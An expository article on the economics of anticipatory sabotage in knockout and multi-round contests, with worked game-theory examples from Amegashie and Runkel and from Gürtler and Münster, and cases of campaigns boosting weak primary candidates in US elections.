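# Anticipatory sabotage of future rivals in multi-stage contests

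## What is sabotage in a contest with several stages?

Anticipatory sabotage means damaging a rival before it has any lead, because it may be a threat in a later stage of a competition. The motive is easiest to see in a knockout with four players. Suppose winning is worth 10 to player 1, 7 to player 2, 5 to player 3 and 2 to player 4, and players who care more about winning are harder to beat. Player 1 meets player 3 in one semi-final, and player 2 meets player 4 in the other. Player 1 may never face player 2, but would much rather face player 4 in the final, and so has a reason to hurt player 2 or help player 4 while the other semi-final is still undecided.

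In economics, a contest is a competition in which players spend resources to win a prize and do not get back what they spend. *Sabotage in Contests*, a survey by Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), lists sport, lobbying, patent races, promotions, lawsuits and war as examples. A player's valuation is what the prize is worth to that player. Effort is whatever a player spends on improving its own chances, and sabotage is spending resources to lower a rival's performance or chance of advancing. A saboteur acts for gain, unlike someone who acts to punish or out of spite. Most cheating also differs from sabotage, since an athlete who takes a banned drug, for example, breaks the rules without damaging anyone else's performance. Some sabotage, such as negative campaigning in elections, is legal.

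Helping a rival's opponent also counts as sabotage. In *Sabotaging Potential Rivals*, Amegashie and Runkel (2005) model a knockout contest in which players can interfere in the other semi-final. They treat support for the weaker semi-finalist as indirect sabotage because it is meant to keep the stronger one out of the final. One of their real cases is Howard Dean, who sought the Democratic nomination for US president in 2004. They suggest he might have been a harder opponent for George W. Bush than John Kerry was. During the primary campaign in autumn 2003, media friendly to Bush ran several negative reports on Dean. Amegashie and Runkel concede that it is difficult to say whether sabotage caused Dean's defeat or whether too few Democrats wanted him in the first place.

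### Two ways of deciding a winner

A model of a contest needs a rule that turns effort into victory. In an all-pay auction, the player with the highest effort always wins, and every player, including the losers, bears the cost of its own effort. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, worked out the equilibria of this game, which are the sets of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. They also explain why a higher valuation is equivalent to greater ability. A player whose cost per unit of effort is half as high behaves exactly like one who bears the full cost and values the prize twice as much, so a single number per player can represent both valuation and ability.

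Suppose two players have valuations Vi and Vj, where Vi is larger. Neither can settle on a fixed effort, because the other would either slightly exceed it or give up, so both randomise. Dziubiński and Jahn (2023), in *Discrete Two Player All-Pay Auction with Complete Information*, state the standard solution. The stronger player picks an effort between zero and Vj, with every level equally likely. The weaker player makes no effort with probability 1 − Vj/Vi, and otherwise picks an effort in the same way as the stronger player.

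The stronger player's chance of winning follows directly. If the weaker player makes no effort, the stronger one wins. If both draw from the same range, each wins half the time. Together that gives

(1 − Vj/Vi) + ½ × (Vj/Vi) = 1 − Vj/(2Vi).

The expected payoffs are Vi − Vj for the stronger player and zero for the weaker. The stronger player can always secure its share, since the weaker will never spend more than Vj and an effort just above Vj therefore wins outright. The weaker player does win sometimes, but on average it spends as much as it gains. (Dziubiński and Jahn show that this changes slightly when effort comes only in whole units: a weaker player whose valuation is close to the stronger one's can then make a small profit.)

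In the four-player knockout, a final against player 2 gives player 1 a 65 per cent chance of winning and an expected payoff of 3. A final against player 4 gives a 90 per cent chance and an expected payoff of 8. The payoff changes far more than the chance of winning because a strong opponent also forces player 1 to spend more. Player 1 spends 3.5 on average against player 2 and only 1 against player 4. Once in the final, player 1 would be willing to spend up to 5, half the value of the prize, to face player 4 instead of player 2.

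Under the other standard rule, luck also affects who wins. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, studied firms that pay workers by rank instead of by output. In models of such tournaments, each player's total is what their effort produces plus a random term, or noise, and the highest total wins. Extra effort raises a player's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it, and if there is enough noise, the players can settle on definite levels of effort. Baye and colleagues note that the tournament becomes the all-pay auction as the noise vanishes.

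### Whom do contestants attack?

Most of the theory of sabotage concerns single-stage contests, and it began with the study of pay. An employee whose bonus depends on rank can gain from a colleague's bad year as well as from their own good one. Chowdhury and Gürtler quote a Microsoft engineer who reported that, under a review system that ranked staff against each other, colleagues would "openly sabotage other people's efforts", often just by withholding information. A worker will add sabotage until the extra chance of winning, multiplied by the gap between the winner's and the loser's prize, no longer covers the extra cost, so a wider gap brings more sabotage. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, concluded that some compression of pay is efficient when firms reward people by comparison. But a smaller gap also weakens honest effort, and Amegashie (2013), in the overview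 *Sabotage in Contests*, notes that output is likely to rise only where destructive behaviour was already a serious problem.

Chen (2003), in *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments*, asked which colleague would suffer most, a question Lazear had not addressed. Chen found that abler members of an organisation attract more attacks, so much so that the ablest may not have the best chance of promotion. Münster (2006), in *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation*, went further and found that under certain conditions everyone ends up with the same chance, however different their abilities.

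Münster's model has at least three contestants, who know one another's abilities. Each chooses how much effort to exert and how much to sabotage each rival. A contestant's output is what its effort produces, minus what its rivals destroy, plus noise, and the contestant with the highest output wins the only prize. The result depends on two further assumptions. Each unit of sabotage destroys the same amount of output, regardless of who the victim is or how much damage it has already suffered. The saboteur's cost depends only on its total sabotage, not on how it divides that total among its rivals.

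Now suppose that contestant C faces A and B and sabotages both, and that A is more likely to win than B. To win, C has to beat both. Destroying a unit of A's output helps C only if C and A would have finished almost level and C also beats B. Destroying a unit of B's output helps only if C and B would have finished almost level and C also beats A. Since C beats B more often than it beats A, damage to A is worth more. Münster needs a condition on the shape of the noise here, which most commonly studied distributions satisfy. C can therefore improve its chance of winning for the same total effort by moving a little sabotage from B to A, so the original division was not an equilibrium. If C sabotages both rivals in equilibrium, A and B must be equally likely to win. The same reasoning holds for every contestant and every pair of rivals, so when all of them sabotage all the others, each of the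 n contestants wins with probability 1/n.

Abler contestants produce more, but their rivals destroy exactly the difference. If A's effort yields four units more than B's, A also loses four units more to sabotage. For many cost functions, the abler contestant ends up worse off because they work harder for the same chance of winning, and they may prefer not to enter.

Players can choose whom to sabotage only when there are at least three of them. With two, each has a single possible victim and decides only how much damage to do. This is true even in a two-player model described by Chowdhury and Gürtler, in which the abler player suffers more sabotage. Adding a third player allows the others to converge on the strongest. The economist Martin Shubik noticed the same effect in 1954 in the "truel", a duel between three people, where the worst shot may be the most likely to survive because the other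 two aim at each other.

The equal-chances result fails when the contestants are too far apart. In Münster's worked example with two strong contestants and one weak one, equal chances are possible as long as the weak one's costs are no more than 2.5 times those of the others. With one strong contestant and two weak ones, Münster's formula puts the limit at 1.6. Above that limit, the weak contestants direct all their sabotage at the strong one, who still remains the favourite. In this model, sabotage should therefore narrow a single outstanding rival's advantage but not remove it. The result also depends on how damage adds up. In Chen's model, each further attack on the same victim does less harm, and the contestant with the highest expected output does not always suffer most. The number of prizes matters too. In *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage*, Hsueh finds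 that several prizes can redirect sabotage toward weaker opponents.

### Reasoning back from the final

In a knockout contest, players face one opponent at a time but can still choose whom to sabotage. Münster explains in the paper's conclusion that semi-finalists also care about whom they would face in the final, so they gain by sabotaging the stronger player in the other semi-final or by helping the weaker one.

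The size of that gain depends on a final that has not yet happened. Game theorists handle this by backward induction. They solve the last stage first, work out what each possible final is worth to each player, and then treat those values as the prizes of the semi-finals. *Overconfidence in Elimination Contest* (2025) uses this method to study knockouts among players who overrate their own chances. The result is a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy at any point in the game. This rules out empty threats. Player 4 cannot scare anyone by vowing to spend 20 in the final, because once there, player 4 would have no reason to spend more than 2.

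For player 1, a place in the final is worth 8 if player 4 wins the other semi-final and 3 if player 2 does. If player 4 has a 20 per cent chance, the place is worth 4 on average. If sabotaging player 2 raises that chance to 50 per cent, the place is worth 5.5. A full solution is harder because player 4's chance depends on how much players 2 and 4 want to reach the final, which depends on whom they expect to meet there. The modeller therefore has to solve both semi-finals together.

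Player 3 also benefits from this sabotage without contributing to it. Player 3 would expect to gain nothing in a final against player 2 but 3 against player 4, so the value of reaching the final rises from 0.6 to 1.5. Player 3 therefore tries harder in the semi-final. Player 1's expected payoff from the whole contest is the difference between the two players' values of reaching the final, and it rises by only 0.6, before subtracting the effort player 1 puts into sabotage.

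Sabotage of one player is a public good for all the others, because it improves everyone else's prospects while only the attacker puts in the effort. Honest effort, by contrast, benefits only the player who makes it. With ten contestants, nine gain from an attack on the tenth, and each of the nine would prefer that someone else carry it out. For this reason, Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, a study of lobbying, concluded that sabotage is a "small number" phenomenon. But the players may not all benefit equally, and one with far more to gain than the others may find an attack worth carrying out alone.

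### Forecasts, leads and imminent attacks

Players who sabotage a current leader are responding to an advantage that has already appeared, such as a high score in an earlier round. *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments*, by Gürtler and Münster, analyses contests in which players hold back early on to avoid becoming such a target. Anticipatory sabotage relies only on a forecast of who will become a rival. When player 1 sabotages player 2, player 2 has won nothing yet and might have lost to player 4 anyway, in which case the sabotage was wasted.

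Anticipatory sabotage also differs from a preemptive attack, which responds to an assault the attacker believes is imminent. Player 1 fears player 2's strength in a later match, not an imminent attack. In relations between states, the closer equivalent is a preventive attack, which aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger.

States may come to face a choice of this kind over artificial intelligence. A state's AI programme is its effort to develop advanced AI, together with the companies, computing capacity and staff it relies on. The programme could look likely to bring a large advantage well before it does, if it ever does. Rival governments could try to damage it early, based on a forecast that may be wrong, or wait for better evidence and risk being unable to catch up. An attacker would bear the expense and the risk of retaliation, while all the state's other rivals would share the benefit.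 Would rival governments still act while the programme's eventual advantage was uncertain?

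## When does the strongest contestant attack a future rival?

In Amegashie and Runkel's (2007) knockout model, whether the strongest player attacks a future rival depends heavily on the seeding, which decides who meets whom in the semi-finals. Under one seeding, only the strongest player sabotages a possible finalist, and under another nobody does. For the third, Amegashie and Runkel could rule out some outcomes but could not find an equilibrium. Their algebra implies that a future rival is worth attacking only if it is stronger than the strongest player's semi-final opponent.

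### The contest without sabotage

Four players have valuations V1 > V2 > V3 > V4, and everyone knows all four. Each match is an all-pay auction, so the stronger finalist expects to gain the difference between the two valuations, and the weaker expects to gain nothing. Suppose the valuations are 10, 8, 6 and 4. For player 1, a final against player 2 is worth 2, one against player 3 is worth 4, and one against player 4 is worth 6. For player 2, a final against player 3 is worth 2, and one against player 4 is worth 4. For player 3, a final against player 4 is worth 2, while player 4 expects to gain nothing from any final.

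The underlying contest comes from *Optimal Seedings in Elimination Tournaments* by Groh, Moldovanu and colleagues (2008), which had circulated as a draft since 2003. They add a small payment k for each finalist, regardless of who wins the final. Without it, some semi-finalists would have nothing to play for and would make no effort. Their opponents would then want to win with the smallest possible positive effort, but no such effort exists, so the semi-final would have no equilibrium. Groh and colleagues solve the contest with k in place and then let k shrink towards zero.

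Suppose player 1 meets player 3 and player 2 meets player 4. Player 4 is playing only for k. Player 2 is playing for k plus the chance that player 3 upsets player 1, which would give player 2 a final it can profit from. As k shrinks, that chance shrinks more slowly, so a place in the final becomes worth many times as much to player 2 as to player 4, and player 2 almost always wins. Player 3 can then expect only a final against player 2, which is worth nothing to player 3, so player 1 almost always wins as well. The two best players meet in the final with a probability approaching one, and the players exert almost no effort before then. Player 1 wins the final 60 per cent of the time and has an expected payoff of 2.

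If player 1 instead meets player 4 in the semi-final and player 2 meets player 3, player 1 again reaches the final almost surely, but players 2 and 3 each get there half the time, so player 1 wins the contest 65 per cent of the time. If players 1 and 2 meet in a semi-final, player 1 loses it 30 per cent of the time and wins the contest only about 53 per cent of the time. Groh and colleagues prove that the strongest player always has its best chance of winning the contest when it meets the fourth-strongest in the semi-final.

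They compared this prediction with results from regional college basketball tournaments in the United States from 1979 to 2003. The highest-ranked of the last four teams won 22 of 25 tournaments when it drew the lowest-ranked in the semi-final, 17 of 25 when it drew the third, and 9 of 14 when it drew the second. This order matches the prediction, but the difference is significant only at the 10 per cent level in their main test. The results are also weak evidence for the all-pay auction in particular because, as Groh and colleagues point out, an earlier result by Horen and Riezman gives the same best seeding for any fixed set of winning chances in which stronger teams do better. They also could not find a good measure of effort, which matters more for sabotage than tournament results do.

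### Paying for an upset

Amegashie and Runkel add a stage before the semi-finals in which each player may spend something on helping the weaker player in the other semi-final. The amount is added to what the weaker player stands to gain by winning that semi-final. It can be read as a bonus for reaching the final or as a subsidy that lowers the cost of effort. The help ends with the semi-final. They prefer to model help rather than harm because help is common in practice, and they argue that in their model it is equivalent to harming the stronger player directly.

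Take the seeding {1,3} and {2,4} again. Let s be the amount player 1 spends on helping player 4, p the chance that player 4 beats player 2, and q the chance that player 3 beats player 1. If nobody else pays for help, then, ignoring the tiny payment k, winning the semi-final is worth

- (V1 − V2) + p(V2 − V4) to player 1,
- p(V3 − V4) to player 3,
- q(V2 − V3) to player 2,
- s to player 4.

Player 1's payoff from its semi-final is the difference between the first two lines. After subtracting the cost of the help, player 1 expects

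(V1 − V2) + p(V2 − V3) − s.

An easier final is worth V2 − V4, but player 1 keeps only V2 − V3 of that (2 out of 4 in the example), because player 3 would also benefit from an easier final and so fights harder. If players 2 and 3 were equally strong, player 1 would keep nothing. Amegashie and Runkel confirm that nobody sabotages in that case under any of the three seedings.

Why does nobody else pay? Player 4 gains nothing in any final. Player 3 would like to meet player 4, but it expects nothing from a semi-final against player 1 and so cannot recover any money it spends. Player 2 has a more serious motive, since it would rather meet player 3 than player 1 in the final. It gains V2 − V3 from that change, so it would never spend more than V2 − V3 on helping player 3. Amegashie and Runkel therefore impose the condition

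V1 − V2 ≥ V2 − V3,

which says that the strongest player leads the second by at least as much as the second leads the third. Under this condition even the most generous help leaves player 3 with less to gain from the semi-final than player 1. Player 3 still expects nothing, and for player 2 the help costs more than it brings in. With valuations such as 10, 9, 6 and 4, where player 2 is close behind player 1 and well ahead of player 3, the condition fails and the proof no longer applies. Amegashie and Runkel leave that case open and describe it as fairly challenging.

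When all the gaps equal x, player 1 does best by spending exactly x/4 on sabotage. Player 3's chance of beating player 1, q, is half the ratio of player 3's value to player 1's, so q = p/(2 + 4p), where p is player 4's chance of beating player 2. Once player 4 has more to gain than player 2, the same rule gives p = 1 − qx/(2s), where s is player 1's spending. With s = x/4, this becomes p = 1 − 2q. Substituting for q gives 2p² = 1, so p is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and q is about 0.15. Player 1's payoff is then x + 0.71x − 0.25x, or about 1.46x, compared with x without sabotage.

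For valuations of 10, 8, 6 and 4, x is 2. Solving the same equations for other amounts of help shows how the return declines.

| Player 1 spends on help | Player 4 beats player 2 | Player 1's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.02 | 0.11 | 2.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 2.91 |
| 1.00 | 0.84 | 2.69 |

The first 0.02 returns about eleven times the outlay, and an outlay of 0.5 makes the weakest player a clear favourite over one that values the prize twice as much. Such small outlays are enough because player 2 gains little from reaching the final. Its strength matters only if it can profit from the final, where it will usually meet player 1. Even in the equilibrium with sabotage, a place in the final is worth only 0.29 to player 2, while player 4 can win a bonus of 0.5. Eliminating a rival that valued the semi-final for its own sake would take a larger outlay,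 so the amount of sabotage in the model is a poor guide to the outlay needed elsewhere, though the direction of the incentive is more robust.

### Who gains and who loses

Amegashie and Runkel compare players' chances of reaching the final. Sabotage lowers this chance for both of the top two players, from almost one to 0.85 for player 1 and from almost one to 0.29 for player 2. They conclude that allowing sabotage makes the contest worse at selecting the best players. However, sabotage can raise player 1's chance of winning the whole contest.

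With sabotage, player 1 reaches the final 85 per cent of the time. It then meets player 4 with probability 0.71 and beats it 80 per cent of the time, or meets player 2 with probability 0.29 and beats it 60 per cent of the time. Its overall chance of winning is 0.85 × (0.71 × 0.8 + 0.29 × 0.6), or about 0.63. The same calculation gives the following chances of winning for the other players.

| | Wins the contest, no sabotage | Wins the contest, sabotage | Payoff, no sabotage | Payoff, sabotage |
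|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 2.00 | 2.91 |
| Player 2 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.21 |

Player 2 loses most of its chance of winning, and the weakest player becomes more likely to win than the second strongest. Without sabotage, player 2's payoff is very slightly positive as long as k is positive, so it would prefer a ban on sabotage. Player 4 gains from being useful to player 1. Player 3 sometimes wins but spends as much on effort as it gains.

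Sabotage raises player 1's chance of winning from 0.60 to 0.63, which adds about 0.33 to its expected winnings. The larger benefit is that player 1's own effort over both rounds falls by 1.09, from 4 to 2.91. After the 0.5 spent on help, the net gain is 0.91. Because most of the benefit comes from an easier final, sabotage can be worthwhile even when it makes player 1 less likely to win. With valuations of 10, 9, 8 and 7, player 1's chance of winning falls from 0.55 to 0.53, because the extra risk in its own semi-final outweighs the benefit of a slightly weaker opponent in the final, but its payoff still rises from 1 to 1.46. With equally spaced valuations, sabotage improves player 1's chance of winning only if the gap between neighbouring valuations is more than about 14 per cent of V1.

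Sabotage is bad for an organiser who values effort. It raises effort in both semi-finals, because player 4 now has a bonus to play for and players 1 and 3 might face a weak opponent in the final. In the example, effort in the semi-finals rises from almost nothing to about 1.1, but expected effort in the final falls from 7.2 to about 4.1, so the total falls from 7.2 to 5.2. Amegashie and Runkel prove that the total falls whenever the gaps are equal. For unequal gaps, they show only that the semi-finals become more intense.

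These results differ from those of the single-stage models in which everyone attacks the strongest. In Chen's model of promotion, a player sabotages only if every less able player does too, and the ablest player cannot gain from a rule that permits sabotage. Here the ablest player is the only saboteur, attacks the second-best player out of fear, and would vote to permit sabotage. Chowdhury and Gürtler therefore list this model among the exceptions to the usual finding that the best players suffer most.

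### When the strongest opponent comes first

If players 1 and 2 instead meet in one semi-final and players 3 and 4 in the other, player 1 would still rather face player 4 than player 3 in the final. In the example, the difference is worth 2 to player 1, but in the only equilibrium nobody pays for help.

Players 3 and 4 have no reason to intervene because they would gain nothing in a final against either of the top two. Player 2 would gain from a weaker finalist, but it expects nothing from a semi-final against player 1, whatever happens in the other match. Player 1's expected payoff is again the final's value to player 1 minus its value to player 2. Those values are 4 and 2 if player 3 is the other finalist, and 6 and 4 if player 4 is, so the payoff is 2 either way. If player 1 intervenes to make the final more valuable to itself, the final becomes more valuable to player 2 by the same amount,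 and player 2 fights harder and cancels the benefit.

Sabotage is a public good for the other contestants, and here player 1 shares the benefit with player 2, the opponent player 1 must beat next. The result holds for every value of k, so it does not depend on the limiting argument used for the other seedings, but it does assume that opponents respond fully to better prospects. If player 2 had a fixed chance of winning the semi-final, as in the older statistical studies of knockouts that Groh and colleagues review, player 1 would keep the whole benefit of an easier final and might well choose sabotage.

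### The unsolved seeding

Most sports use the remaining arrangement, {1,4} and {2,3}. Player 2 has the most to gain from interference, since meeting player 4 instead of player 1 in the final is worth V2 − V4, or 4. Players 1 and 3 would each gain 2 from a different result in the other semi-final.

Amegashie and Runkel look for equilibria in which every player chooses a definite amount of help. They first rule out an equilibrium with no sabotage. Players 2 and 3 both expect to lose to player 1 in the final, so they are evenly matched in a semi-final that is worth almost nothing to either of them. A tiny amount of help for player 3 is enough to decide it. That help raises player 1's payoff from 3 to just under 4, so player 1 would not abstain if everyone else did.

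An equilibrium in which only player 1 spends fails for a related reason. Half of any positive amount would have the same effect, so player 1 always wants to spend less. But spending nothing would make the match even again, so player 1 has no best amount to spend.

They also show that in any equilibrium of this kind, either player 2 or player 3 would sabotage, but not both, possibly alongside player 1. A lone saboteur would have to be player 2. They could not establish whether such an equilibrium exists, because tiny changes in help make the winning chances jump. They do not work out the possibility that players randomise over how much to spend. The case still seems to be open, which is an important gap because the seeding is so common. Nobody can yet say from this model whether the usual sporting draw encourages attacks on future rivals more or less than the alternatives.

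### Examples from elections

American elections resemble this knockout because each party first chooses a nominee and the nominees then compete. Besides the case of Howard Dean in 2004, Amegashie and Runkel repeat Chen's remark that Mario Cuomo, a governor of New York and for years a leading presidential prospect, faded because too many people saw him as a potential rival. They offer no evidence of who acted against Cuomo or how. They also mention Republican donors who gave money to the independent candidate Ralph Nader in 2004 to draw votes from John Kerry, but they note that Kerry was by then a current opponent.

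The 2012 Senate race in Missouri is a closer match. During the Republican primary, Democratic senator Claire McCaskill ran television advertisements attacking each of the three main candidates. She later admitted in a book that the one about Todd Akin, whom her campaign considered the weakest opponent, was meant to help him with Republican voters, according to St. Louis Public Radio's *McCaskill proud of pro-Akin moves in 2012, leaning toward Iran deal*. Akin won the primary and lost the election. McCaskill is player 1 helping player 4, and her stated motive is the one in the model.

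Democrats repeated the tactic on a larger scale ten years later. Aguilera (2022), citing a *Washington Post* analysis, reports that they intervened in 13 Republican primaries to support the more extreme candidate, and puts the spending at nearly $19 million. CNN (2022) counted six races where the candidate Democrats had boosted won the nomination, and called the meddling very effective. One was for governor of Illinois, where the Democrat J.B. Pritzker, once considered potentially vulnerable, was leading Darren Bailey 54 per cent to 43.

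None of this shows that the help changed who held office. Nobody knows how Pritzker would have done against a different Republican. In Colorado, Democrats tried and failed to promote weaker opponents, then won those races anyway, as Kyle Kondik notes in the University of Virginia's *Q&A*. The cases also reached the news because someone intervened, so they can't be used to estimate how often candidates in the same position leave the other party's primary alone. They do show that some campaigns reason as Amegashie and Runkel describe. The tactic is also dangerous. Critics warned that an extreme nominee might win, and in the worked example player 4's chance of taking the prize rises from zero to 16 per cent.

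### What the result assumes

In the final, every player returns to its original strength, so player 1 never faces an opponent it has made stronger. If the help of 0.5 to player 4 lasted, a final against player 4 would be worth 5.5 to player 1 instead of 6, which would weaken the incentive for sabotage but not remove it. Lasting harm to player 2 would strengthen the incentive, because player 1 would benefit even if player 2 reached the final. Assuming that the effects are temporary can therefore bias the result either way, depending on whether the sabotage is seen as helping player 4 or harming player 2. Amegashie and Runkel name permanent effects as a possible extension.

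A stronger restriction is that players cannot sabotage their current opponents. In the example, player 1 would have a reason to sabotage player 3. Player 1's payoff is the gap between its own value of reaching the final and player 3's, so paying one unit to reduce player 3's value by one unit would return that unit, plus a little more because a weaker player 3 also leaves player 2 with less to hope for. But player 3 could attack player 1 in the same way, and player 2 could attack player 4. In *When sabotage fails*, Klunover (2021) studied a four-player knockout in which only some players are willing to sabotage others, and found conditions under which the unwilling players are more likely to win, so being a saboteur is not clearly an advantage when players can attack their current opponents.

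Victims also cannot retaliate, because all players choose their sabotage at the same time, before the semi-finals, and can only compete afterwards. Player 2 therefore takes no revenge when it meets player 1 in the final, which happens a quarter of the time. In the example, player 1 gains 0.91 from sabotage, so the threat of revenge would deter it if the expected loss were greater than roughly that amount. *Sabotage in Asymmetric Contests* (Harbring, Irlenbusch and colleagues, 2004) reports an experiment in which participants sabotaged less when the victim could learn who had done it, and retaliation was a common motive. Retaliation seems likely to matter wherever attackers are easy to identify, which may be partly why contestants would prefer to help a rival's opponent. Amegashie and Runkel observe that people frown on a politician who attacks a rival but do not object to one who praises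 the rival's opponent.

The most important assumption for anticipatory sabotage is that all four valuations are common knowledge. Player 1 does not know who will win the other semi-final, because the players there randomise their efforts, but it knows for certain that player 2 would be the harder opponent. The model therefore includes anticipation but no uncertainty about who will be strong.

A small change to the example suggests how such uncertainty would weaken the motive for sabotage. Suppose player 1 believes that one of the two players in the other semi-final is the stronger, and is right with probability r. If player 1 is right, the supposed favourite has a valuation of 8 and the supposed outsider 4. If not, these valuations are swapped. A final is then worth 6 − 4r to player 1 against the supposed favourite and 2 + 4r against the supposed outsider, so the advantage of meeting the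 outsider is 8r − 4. When the forecast is always right, the advantage is 4, as before. It falls to 2 when r = 3/4 and to zero when r = 1/2, because sabotaging the supposed favourite is then as likely to help the stronger player as to hurt it.

That calculation covers only the value of the final and holds everyone's behaviour fixed. A full solution would have to specify what the other players know about their own strength and what they reveal by how they compete. It would also have to let player 1 act at more than one point. Amegashie and Runkel allow interference only before the semi-finals, so their player 1 never has to choose between interfering now and waiting until it knows more.

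## When does it pay to wait, or to attack the weakest?

*Sabotage in dynamic tournaments* (Gürtler and Münster, 2010) models three players who compete over two rounds for one prize. They can sabotage one another in each round, they see the standings between rounds, and nobody is eliminated after the first. If all three start level, there is an equilibrium in which they do nothing until the last round. If one starts slightly behind, the other two are likely to attack that player in the first round.

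### A race with two rounds

In each round, a player can move one step forward at no cost. The player can also push one of the two rivals, but not both, one step back at a cost of c. Everyone sees the positions after the first round. After the second, the player furthest ahead wins the prize, V, and a random draw settles any tie. Gürtler and Münster assume that c is less than V/18, so sabotage is cheap compared with the prize. They also assume that players work (take the free step) unless this would strictly lower their payoff. The examples below use V = 180 and c = 9.

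All three players are equally able, so a player is dangerous only because of its position.

In the last round everyone works, because a step forward can no longer provoke an attack. The players only have to choose whom to push back. The table shows the last-round equilibria that Gürtler and Münster use, with expected payoffs listed from the leading player to the last. The payoffs are net of the cost of sabotage in that round.

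| Positions before the last round | Who attacks whom | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| All level | Each attacks a different rival | 51, 51, 51 |
| Two level, one a step behind | The front-runners attack each other, and the underdog attacks either at random | 36, 36, 81 |
| Two level, one at least two steps behind | The front-runners attack each other | 81, 81, 0 |
| One a step ahead of two level rivals | Both rivals attack the leader | 0, 81, 81 |
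| All one step apart | The leader attacks the second player, and both rivals attack the leader | 51, 51, 51 |
| One a step ahead of the second, the third at least two steps further back | The leader usually attacks the second player, who occasionally attacks the leader | 171, 0, 0 |
| One two steps ahead of two level rivals | Both rivals attack the leader, who attacks either at random | 81, 36, 36 |
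| One two steps ahead of the second, the third further back | Nobody attacks | 180, 0, 0 |
| One at least three steps ahead | Nobody attacks | 180, 0, 0 |

When a player faces two rivals who are level with each other, a one-step lead is worse than no lead. The player's expected payoff is 51 if it is level with them, 0 if it is one step ahead, 81 if two steps ahead and 180 if three steps ahead. If it leads by one step, each rival can push it back a step, which leaves it one step behind both. Attacking cannot save it, because it can push back only one rival. The rivals cannot erase a three-step lead, because together they can take away only two steps.

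The two-step case is less certain. One attack is not enough to catch the leader, so neither rival wants to attack unless the other does too. This creates a second equilibrium, in which nobody attacks and the leader takes the whole prize. Gürtler and Münster set it aside because both rivals would gain by attacking together, but this assumes that they can coordinate.

The best position in a close race is one step behind two tied front-runners. The front-runners push each other back, which brings the underdog level with them. The underdog then pushes one of them out of contention and has an even chance against the other, so it wins half the time and each front-runner wins a quarter of the time.

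### Why nobody wants to be ahead

Now suppose all three players start level. Gürtler and Münster show that there is a subgame perfect equilibrium in which nobody works or sabotages in the first round. The players reach the last round still level, and each expects a payoff of V/3 − c, or 51.

A player who departs from this has three options, all worse than doing nothing, even though work is free. If it works, it goes one step ahead of two level rivals, both attack it, and it gets nothing. If it pushes one rival back without working, it shares the lead with the other and expects 36 from the last round, or 27 after the cost of the early attack. If it does both, the players are one step apart and it ends up with 42.

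If sabotage were impossible, everyone would work in both rounds and expect 60. The possibility of sabotage lowers that by 9 for each player, but the organiser loses far more. The players' total progress falls from six steps to zero, because they take no steps in the first round, and in the last they take three forward and push one another three back. Half of this loss is direct damage, and the other half is first-round work that the players were afraid to do.

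There is also an equilibrium in which everyone works in the first round, again without early sabotage. It depends on which equilibrium would follow in the last round if one player stayed idle and fell one step behind two front-runners. In the equilibrium shown in the table, this underdog expects 81, compared with 51 if it had kept up, so it would rather stay idle. In another, the underdog attacks one front-runner, who attacks the other front-runner, who picks a target at random. The underdog then expects only 36, so it does better by working in the first round.

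Gürtler and Münster find this version less plausible because a player must attack the underdog, or accept that someone will, while a front-runner is still ahead of that player. They argue that the leader is the natural target, and if players always attack someone who is ahead, the equilibrium no longer holds. This argument rests on a judgement about how people coordinate, which can't be proved mathematically. Neither version involves early sabotage, so the case for delaying attacks in an even race is somewhat stronger than the case for delaying work. But they do not try to find every equilibrium of the game.

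### Attacking the player at the back

The results change when players 1 and 2 start level and player 3 starts one step behind. If these positions hold until the final round, player 3 will have the highest expected payoff, at 81 against 36 for each front-runner. If player 3 falls one step further behind, it will have no chance, and the front-runners can expect 81 each. They therefore have a strong reason to attack player 3 before the final round.

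In the equilibrium that Gürtler and Münster describe, all three players work in the first round. Each front-runner also attacks the underdog with probability

x = 1/2 + √(1/4 − c/(2(V/3 − c))),

which is 0.90 in the example. The front-runners never attack each other in this round. The underdog attacks each of them with a probability of only 0.08 and otherwise attacks nobody.

The formula comes from the underdog's choice. An early attack by the underdog makes a difference to its prospects only if exactly one front-runner attacks it. If both do, it is too far back to recover. If neither does, it can expect 81 in the last round whether or not it attacks. The chance that exactly one attacks is 2x(1 − x), and in that case the underdog's own attack leaves the players one step apart, which is worth V/3 − c. The underdog is willing to randomise only if the expected gain equals the cost:

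2x(1 − x)(V/3 − c) = c.

The formula for x is the larger solution. In the example, the chance is about 0.18 and the gain is 51, which gives 9. The smaller solution does not work here because the front-runners would be willing to randomise only if the underdog's chances of attacking them added up to more than one.

On average, the front-runners push the underdog back 1.8 steps, while each front-runner loses 0.08 of a step. The underdog's expected payoff is below 1, compared with about 72 for each front-runner. Starting one step behind therefore costs a player almost all of their expected payoff, although being one step behind just before the last round would be an advantage.

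An attack on the underdog helps both front-runners, so each would prefer that the other carry it out. Attacking adds about 39 to a front-runner's payoff if the other does not attack, but only about 5.7 if the other does, which is less than the attack's cost of 9. Since neither knows what the other will do, both attack 81 per cent of the time, even though one attack is usually enough. Konrad argued that in large contests, players leave sabotage to one another and too little takes place. When there are two attackers who cannot coordinate and have a great deal to lose, the same shared benefit leads to duplicate attacks.

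This is anticipatory sabotage of a player who is currently losing. Single-stage models usually predict attacks on the favourite, and in this model too the favourite is the main target in the last round. Attacking the underdog early makes sense only if the underdog would be a serious threat later and a single attack now can remove it for good. A player who was already far behind would not be worth attacking.

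### More players and more rounds

The three-player race is very simple, since players advance in whole steps and work is free. Gürtler and Münster therefore also study a contest with three or more players and two or more stages. At every stage, players choose how much to work and how much to sabotage each rival, and both are costly. Luck affects the final result, and the players may differ in ability, within limits.

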